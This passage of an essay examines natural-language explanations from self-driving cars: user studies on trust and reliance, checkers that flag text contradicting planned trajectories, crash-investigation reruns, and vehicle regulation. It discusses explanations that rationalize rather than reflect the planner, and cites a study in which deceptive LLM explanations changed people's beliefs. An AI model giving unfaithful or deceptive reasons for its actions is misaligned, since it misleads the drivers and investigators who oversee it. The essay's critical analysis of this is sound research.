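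To get reliable reasons, Yu and colleagues tested software that compares the text with the trajectory and flags contradictions. They gave language models the planned positions, with or without measurements relative to the lane. The lane measurements helped every model. The best model caught 21 of the 26 contradictions and wrongly flagged four of the 74 plans that matched their text.

Contradictions were a useful sign of danger. Of the nine unsafe trajectories among the 100, seven contradicted the text. The best checker flagged all seven, but it also flagged 18 safe trajectories. A car that discarded every flagged trajectory would have discarded 25 to avoid seven unsafe ones. It would have kept the other two unsafe trajectories, because they did exactly what the text described.

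Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds, and one of the more accurate checkers took 3.75 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 42 meters. A faster model took about 102 milliseconds but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching plans. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduced one checker's false alarms, but it also cut the share of contradictions caught from 88% to 60%. The researchers ran all these checks on recorded plans, so they don't know whether a car that acted on the alarms would drive more safely.

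## How spoken reasons change trust and reliance

A safety driver does a version of the check that Yu and colleagues gave to software. The driver hears the car's reason for a maneuver, watches the road and decides whether to let it go ahead. A useful explanation would lead the driver to step in more often when the car is about to make a mistake, and less often when it isn't.

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" to mean relying on the car when it is right and not when it is wrong. Reliance is something a person does, such as letting the car brake by itself. Trust is the attitude that something will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable, a common definition used in *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019). People who trust a car more will usually rely on it more, but that is an improvement only if the extra reliance comes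 when the car is right.

### How more trust can make a car less safe

In an invented example, a safety driver supervises 1,000 maneuvers, and the car's plan is right in 900 of them and wrong in 100. Without explanations, the driver doesn't intervene in 80% of the cases where the plan is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. One kind of explanation raises both figures by ten percentage points, while another raises the first by ten points and lowers the second by ten.

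| | Needless takeovers | Mistakes not caught | Plans left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 180 | 30 | 750 |
| Explanation that reassures equally | 90 | 40 | 850 |
| Explanation that helps tell right from wrong | 90 | 20 | 830 |

The reassuring explanation increases the driver's share of correct decisions from 79% to 87%, because most of the car's plans were already right. But the driver also misses ten more mistakes. If a missed mistake is more than nine times as dangerous as a needless takeover, the explanation makes the car less safe. That seems likely when the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, although a sudden takeover can also cause a crash.

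Asking drivers only how much they trust the car might not reveal any difference between the two kinds of explanation, since drivers intervene about equally often with both. Many studies measure only trust. For example, Luo and colleagues report that their explanation system increased trust by over 30% in ordinary surroundings, but either kind of explanation could have produced that increase.

### Stating the action, the reason or both

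*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) measured both how people drove and how they felt. Sixty-four students steered a simulated car along a 12 km course, and the car braked by itself for hazards such as jaywalkers or debris. One group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

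Students who heard only the action drove worst, going over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made people passive, as if the car had taken charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. Among students who didn't hear the action, hearing the reason made no difference to their driving. The reason may therefore have helped mainly by undoing the harm of announcing the action.

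Drivers who heard both parts of the message drove most safely but reported more negative feelings. Koo and colleagues think the longer message was too much to take in while driving. People preferred "Obstacle ahead" by itself, so a carmaker that chose messages by popularity would have rejected the one associated with the safest driving.

The other five safety measures, which included collisions and missed stop signs, showed no significant differences, so some of the effect could be chance. Every message was true, so the study doesn't show whether drivers would have noticed a false one.

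### Before or after the maneuver

Du and colleagues tested the timing of spoken reasons with 32 people in a simulator built around a real sedan. The car did all the driving, and each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected maneuvers in each. The car gave no reasons in one drive, gave its reasons seven seconds before acting in another, and gave them within a second after acting in a third. In the remaining drive, it gave a reason and then asked permission, for example to pull over for an emergency vehicle.

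People rated trust highest when the car gave its reason before acting. Average trust across the "before" and "after" drives was no higher than with no explanation at all, so the benefit depended on the timing. Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly between the four drives. Asking permission didn't improve trust ratings, and people thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained itself and acted.

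However, the drives also differed in their events, which could explain some of the difference in trust. The "before" drive included an oversized vehicle blocking the road, while the "after" drive included a truck that stopped abruptly.

A car can't always explain a maneuver seven seconds ahead. At 40 km/h, it covers 78 meters in that time, and Alpamayo-R1 plans only 6.4 seconds ahead. A car can announce a new route that early, but it can't give the same warning about a pedestrian who has just stepped off the curb. So the timing that built the most trust can't be used for some of the maneuvers that people would most want explained.

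### Wrong reasons for good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied what happens when the driving is good but the explanation is wrong. They showed 232 people videos of nine simulated driving scenes, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Everyone saw each scene three times, with a different explanation each time. In one scene the car braked for a pedestrian, and the correct explanation gave that as the reason. Another explanation described the braking correctly but attributed it to a cyclist. In the third, the car was "merging right" because of a cyclist, so both the action and the reason were wrong.

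| Average response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The last row surprised the researchers, because the car drove identically in all three versions. Confidence fell further when the wrongly stated action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. But the loss of confidence seems to have been specific to the scenes. After 27 videos, 18 of them with false explanations, people's general trust in self-driving cars had hardly changed, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

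These people may have been right to lose confidence. If the explanation came from the driving model, the word "cyclist" might mean that the model confuses pedestrians with cyclists, which could matter at the next crosswalk. If a separate system wrote the explanation, the error is evidence only about that system. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that carmakers could reassure riders that the car drives well even when its explanations are bad, but they warn that this could mislead people if the driving and explanation systems are connected.

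A carmaker might also avoid visible errors by being vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the explanations used general words such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign", which hid any mistakes in what the car had recognized. The explanations on the other two rides were specific, and one in 22 contained a mistake on one ride and 12 in 24 on the other. The mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist, never affected the driving. People could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

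| Explanations | Felt safety (1–7) | Anxiety (1–7) | Urge to take over (1–7) | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

Anxiety and button presses were significantly higher on the ride with many mistakes than on either of the other two. The paper's abstract says that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference between the vague and nearly accurate rides was tiny and not significant.

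Vague wording thus kept people about as calm as specific wording that was almost always right. They would have heard the same vague sentences, and stayed just as calm, if the car had misidentified half of what it detected. That may be acceptable for a passenger in a car that drives well. But a safety driver would miss a warning that the car was making mistakes, which would put the explanation in the second row of the invented example.

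### False reasons that fit the scene

In both experiments, people could catch the errors by looking at the road. Neither experiment tested a false reason that fit the scene, such as "slowing for the pedestrian" when there was a pedestrian but the car was slowing for something else. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the researchers prepared the explanations and counted them as correct if they fit the video. A false reason that fit the video would look the same to viewers, so it would presumably get the same scores as the explanations counted as correct.

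Two studies from outside driving make this more worrying. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations about news headlines changed people's minds more often than honest ones did. Those explanations supported false claims, whereas a car's explanation can be right about the street and wrong only about why the car acted, which is even harder for the listener to notice. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people were worse at spotting the AI's mistakes with text alone than with saliency maps.

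A direct test would have people supervise a simulated car whose plans are sometimes dangerous. Half would hear reasons that an intervention had confirmed, and half would hear reasons chosen only because they fit the scene. The researchers would count takeovers separately for safe and dangerous plans. Both groups might report the same trust, but the counts would show whether the confirmed reasons helped people catch more of the dangerous plans.

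### When silence is better

Passengers can find even a true reason unwelcome. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual self-driving car. On some rides, a recorded voice announced every event as it happened. On others, the car spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a policy the researchers had fixed in advance. The passengers watched the road, watched a video on a phone, or did a counting task on the phone with regular breaks.

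| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption (1–7), always speaking → selective | Usefulness (1–7), always speaking → selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Speak at once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
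| Later arrival time | Counting task | Wait | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Wait | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Waiting reduced the interruption without a significant loss of usefulness. Hamid and colleagues delayed only news that would still matter 20 seconds later, so their result is consistent with the finding that reasons should come before the maneuver. A reason for braking at a crosswalk would no longer be useful by then.

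Silence interrupted people least, but they also found it less useful. Average trust was practically the same under both policies (4.95 and 4.96). People who already trusted self-driving cars tended to favor the selective policy, while people who didn't were more likely to want the announcements. In the emergency-vehicle row, the message and its timing were the same under both policies, yet the interruption scores differed by 0.56, so small differences in the other ratings are weak evidence.

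Some passengers disliked the silence because, in one passenger's words, it "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Wanting that evidence is reasonable, but an announcement provides it only if it comes from the system that drives the car.

Another way to choose when to speak is to compare the maneuver with what the person expects. The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) warns that explaining every action can overload people, and recommends explaining the actions that would surprise them. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a system that follows a version of this rule:

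1. The passenger asks the car to hurry, drive gently or stop. A language model restates the request and asks for confirmation.
2. A driving network, trained by trial and error, changes the car's speed every second.
3. A second language model judges whether the car's action conflicts with the request or delays it for a safety reason. If not, the car stays silent.
4. If there is a conflict, a third language model picks the nearby hazard that seems most relevant to safety and explains the action in a "friendly and reassuring tone".

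The rule for speaking is sensible, because a passenger who asked the car to hurry will probably wonder why it is slowing down. But the reason the car gives is a rationalization, because the third model chooses it using a summary of the surroundings rather than information from the driving network. In one example that the paper presents as a success, the car said it was accelerating to merge smoothly with traffic. It had no lane to merge into, because the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the car could only change its speed.

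The car also stays silent in a dangerous situation if its action matches the passenger's request. For example, if a passenger asks it to hurry and it speeds toward a pedestrian it hasn't detected, it gives no message. It would therefore still need warnings based on risk. Braoui and colleagues tested the system only in simulation and without passengers, so its effect on trust is unknown. Their first module correctly interpreted 32 of 33 sample requests, but it mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request to drive gently.

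### Passengers and drivers

A robotaxi passenger can do little with an explanation of why the car braked. They might ask the car to pull over, or decide not to ride again. For them, appropriate reliance is mostly a choice about whether to use the service, and a record of many trips would inform that choice better than an explanation of why the car braked at one crosswalk.

A driver who may have to take over needs information about the current maneuver quickly. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes two steps: the driver takes the wheel and pedals, then carries out the right maneuver. Together these usually take a few seconds. In the simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the request to take over came seven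 seconds before a collision. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes 2.8 of those seconds, while "Obstacle ahead" takes less than one.

Drivers can also start to ignore messages that come too often. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) describes a system that predicted how drivers would respond and used the predictions to decide when to prompt them. The drivers' decisions improved, but one participant reported that continuous beeping made people indifferent to the prompts. A spoken reason for every routine slowdown could have the same effect, and the driver might then ignore an important one.

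Reassurance can be a problem for drivers. In another simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people with more trust in the automation paid less attention to monitoring it. The study doesn't show that explanations cause this. But if explanations raise trust without helping drivers recognize the automation's mistakes, drivers may watch the road less and miss more of them.

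Most of the evidence on explanations can't settle how they change reliance, because it comes from people who weren't driving. Kaufman and colleagues asked viewers whether they would prefer to take control, and Omeiza and colleagues asked about the urge to do so and counted button presses. Du and colleagues told participants not to take over. Only Koo and colleagues measured driving, and their car only braked by itself while the student steered. All of these studies used simulators or videos, where a wrong decision can't hurt anyone. There is little evidence from real roads beyond CW-Net's trial, in which a display corrected a safety driver's beliefs about the car in a few situations.

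### The case for reassurance

Defenders of imperfect explanations can argue that calm is valuable in itself. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment, also led by Koo, in which hearing what the car was about to do made drivers less anxious. In the study by Omeiza and colleagues, one mistake in 22 explanations did no visible harm, and some passengers said the explanations had made them less anxious. If a self-driving car is safer than the alternatives, even a false explanation could also protect nervous people by calming them enough to ride in it.

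The evidence for the calming effect is mixed. Du and colleagues found no change in anxiety and suggest that this was because their car did all the driving, while the people in the 2016 experiment shared control. If so, explanations may calm drivers more than passengers, and false calm is most dangerous in drivers. Omeiza and colleagues did not include a ride without explanations, so their ratings can't show that any explanation was better than none.

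A user study in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) found insufficient evidence that incorrect explanations would make more than 60% of people less comfortable. Such errors could still bother half of all passengers, or as many as 60%, so the result does not show that they are harmless.

It is also unclear from this argument why the reassurance has to include a cause. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. If that holds in cars, "the car is slowing down and you don't need to do anything" might calm a passenger as well as "slowing for the pedestrian" does, without making a claim about the planner that could be false. That message would be wrong for a safety driver, who may need to intervene.

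## Using the text as a record for engineers, investigators and regulators

A sentence that reassures a passenger for a few seconds can stay in the car's log, where other people may read it months later. An engineer might search a million such sentences for signs of a fault. A crash investigator might have only one that matters, written just before the impact. A regulator's needs differ from both, because a regulator has to decide whether the whole fleet may drive.

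### What each reader needs

An engineer searching for clips to study can use text that merely correlates with the car's behavior, because the search only has to find promising candidates. Of the 25 plans that Yu and colleagues' best checker flagged for contradicting their text, seven were unsafe, compared with about two in 25 picked at random.

If a model never detected a cyclist, its text probably doesn't mention one, so searching the text for "cyclist" would miss the failure. Engineers also need searches that don't rely on the text, such as searches for hard braking or for objects that came too close.

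An investigator has to explain one particular crash. Even if a model's reasons are faithful 90% of the time, the one it gave before that crash may not be. The rate could also be lower for crashes, because whatever went wrong with the driving may have affected the text too. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that the lack of explanations in end-to-end driving becomes a more serious problem after a crash, but an unfaithful explanation wouldn't solve it.

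A regulator needs evidence about situations that haven't happened yet. Ten thousand logged sentences about yielding to cyclists wouldn't show that the cars yielded, but tests could. If a car passes n independent tests without a failure, a rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Three hundred encounters with cyclists without a failure would suggest a failure rate below 1%, but only in conditions like those tested. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), plans to assess automated driving in this general way. The White House's Office of Management and Budget lists a proposed rule that would lead to tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". A regulator could test explanations this way too, by removing the cyclist from hundreds of scenes and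 counting how often the words and the plan both changed.

### A log entry that reads "yielding to cyclist"

Suppose a car that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA) hits a cyclist at 40 km/h. Three seconds before the impact, it logged the text "yielding to cyclist". The planned positions saved with that text cover the next six seconds and are evenly spaced, 1.1 meters apart, so the car didn't plan to slow down.

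The sentence shows that the model produced those words at that moment. The model may have produced "cyclist" because of the cyclist, a parked bicycle, or a kind of street where the training explanations often mentioned cyclists. The sentence doesn't show that the cyclist affected the plan, but comparing it with the planned positions does show that the words and the plan didn't match.

The sensor data can show where the cyclist was and when they came into view. The control data can show whether the car followed its plan and whether a backup system tried to brake. An investigator can also work out whether the car could have stopped. It was 33 meters from the point of impact when the model wrote the sentence. Braking at 5 m/s², it would have needed

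v² / 2a = 11.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 12.3 meters

plus 11 meters for each second of delay. Even after a one-second delay, it would have stopped about 10 meters short. None of this depends on the text.

An investigator can test whether the plan responded to the cyclist by removing the cyclist from the images, rerunning the model and comparing the plans. The investigator should first rerun the model many times with nothing changed, because a model like Alpamayo-R1 starts each plan from random noise and may produce a different one each time. If the car fails to slow in 95 of 100 unchanged reruns, the fault is systematic, but if it fails in only two, the crash may have come from a rare bad plan, which is a different problem for the engineers to fix.

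| What happens without the cyclist | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The plan stays the same, but the text no longer mentions a cyclist | The cyclist affected the words but not the plan |
| The plan and the text both stay the same | Neither depended on this cyclist |
| The car plans to speed up | The cyclist held the car back, but not enough |
| The planned path shifts sideways | The model responded to the cyclist by steering |

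If the plan stays the same, the investigator still has to find out why the model didn't respond to the cyclist. To do this, they put the cyclist back and change other inputs, such as the light, the cyclist's distance or the record of the car's recent motion. If the car brakes when that record shows it already slowing, the original plan may have mostly continued the car's steady speed.

These reruns require the exact software version and the inputs as the model received them, so a company that keeps only the sentence and a compressed video can't check whether the sentence was true.

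### What the rules require

In their 2021 survey, Atakishiyev and colleagues say that self-driving cars must provide explanations to comply with the rules in many jurisdictions, citing the EU's data protection law and its guidelines on trustworthy AI. But the main rules on automated vehicles in late 2026 concern event records, crash reports and evidence of safety. None of the rules described below requires a car to give a reason in words.

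In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The two regulations have different legal effects. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted one of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on June 24. This regulation binds drivers and carmakers only once a country brings it into national law. The US takes part in the agreement behind it, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can notify the forum if it is unable to adopt such a regulation.

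The other is draft UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of automated vehicles under a separate agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on July 30, 2026. They have six months to object, so the regulation is not yet in force in early December. It fails if more than a fifth of them object.

Both documents rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a "safety case" and monitoring of cars in service, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. A manufacturer could include the car's explanations in that argument, but would then need evidence that they are reliable.

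Cars must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data about the system's performance, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. TRL, a British transport research organization, says such a recorder stores time-stamped flags for events such as a collision or a severe system failure. These events also trigger a more detailed recording, which helps investigators work out what happened.

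GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the experts responsible for the recorder agreed to add a requirement to the draft for camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In the cyclist example, at 40 km/h, the images would cover the last 78 meters before the impact. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists an earlier addition about "detected objects", proposed by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. A record of those objects would help show whether the software had registered the cyclist, but not whether its plan had changed in response.

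Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but it covers only certain uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and driving a car isn't one of them. Article 2(2) also exempts AI safety components in type-approved vehicles from nearly all of the Act's direct requirements.

Under Article 109, the European Commission must instead take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account when it adopts certain new vehicle rules. Those standards include automatic logging and giving users enough information to interpret a system's output, so the new rules could still include a duty closer to explanation. The Commission might add one by amending its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles.

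Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorized company responsible for how its car drives itself. The government can require companies to collect and share information, and a company can commit an offense by giving false or misleading information about safety. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without deciding who is to blame. It doesn't require a car to record its reasons. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the Act into full effect in the second half of 2027. TRL notes that the recorder can help settle liability by showing whether the automated system was in control, even without an explanation of the maneuver.

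In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The company in the example would have five days to report because its car hit a cyclist. The same deadline applies to crashes that kill someone, send someone to the hospital or set off an air bag. Less serious crashes of automated cars go into monthly reports.

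The company writes the narrative on the form, and the order doesn't require the company to include the car's own text. The company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential. If it reports untruthfully, it risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep these requirements. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that each report takes two hours of work: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager. The agency rejected calls for independent verification, partly because it would delay the reports. NHTSA treats the reports as an early warning and investigates further where necessary. It uses the narrative much as an engineer can use the car's text, to decide what to investigate.

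### When a company's account didn't match its data

Even simple entries in these reports can be wrong. NHTSA found that companies had classified driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, and has been working with them to correct the records.

A far more serious case involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 meters. Cruise's crash report to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the car's video showed it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

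According to Cruise's recall notice, the dragging happened because the software detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic. If the car had generated a written explanation, a faithful one would have been "pulling over after a side impact". That sentence would have given the software's actual reason for moving the car, even though it misdescribed the collision. Investigators would have needed the sentence to find the software fault and the video to see that the collision was not a side impact.

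Written reasons wouldn't have stopped Cruise from leaving the dragging out of its report. The company already had a video of the dragging, and people at Cruise decided what to include.

### Misplaced blame and faster searches

Critics can argue that people will treat stored text as testimony. After the crash with the cyclist, the company could quote "yielding to cyclist" as proof that its car had tried to give way, while the cyclist's lawyer could quote the same words as proof that the car knew about the cyclist and kept going anyway. The company's claim conflicts with the planned positions, and the lawyer's treats a language model's output as a driver's knowledge, even though the words may have had no connection to the plan.

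A crash report could spread the mistake. If the company wrote in the report's narrative that the car "was yielding to the cyclist", it would be repeating its log accurately but misdescribing what the car did. NHTSA might catch the error by requesting the trajectory, but a member of the public who read only the narrative couldn't.

Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap" when it is unclear whether a person or an automated system caused a crash. A sentence about yielding can seem to close that gap by presenting the car as a well-meaning driver. Gyevnar and colleagues saw this risk in talking about goals after a crash.

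The text matters for responsibility if a safety driver saw it. A driver who read "yielding to cyclist" had a reason not to brake, whether or not the explanation was faithful. An investigator therefore needs to know exactly what the display showed and when, and the best evidence is a stored copy of the text.

Defenders of stored text can add that it speeds up the search for faults and needs very little storage. A 40-token reason takes roughly 200 bytes, so even if a car recorded one with every plan, ten times a second, an hour of driving would add only about 7 megabytes. In the cyclist example, an engineer who saw the contradiction would know at once that this plan deserved attention, and a search for similar contradictions might find the same fault in drives that ended safely.

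Companies should keep the text, because the harm critics describe comes from how people use it later. Deleting it would lose useful leads and wouldn't prevent false accounts, since Cruise's employees wrote theirs without using any text from the car. Companies should store each sentence with its time, the software version and the inputs needed for a rerun. They shouldn't include a sentence in any statement of what caused a crash until a rerun has confirmed it.

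Even if the text is stored carefully, courts could start to treat logged sentences as admissions, which would give companies a reason to train their models to write "proceeding with caution" before every maneuver. Such stock sentences would be hard to use against a company in court, but they would also give engineers little help in finding faults.
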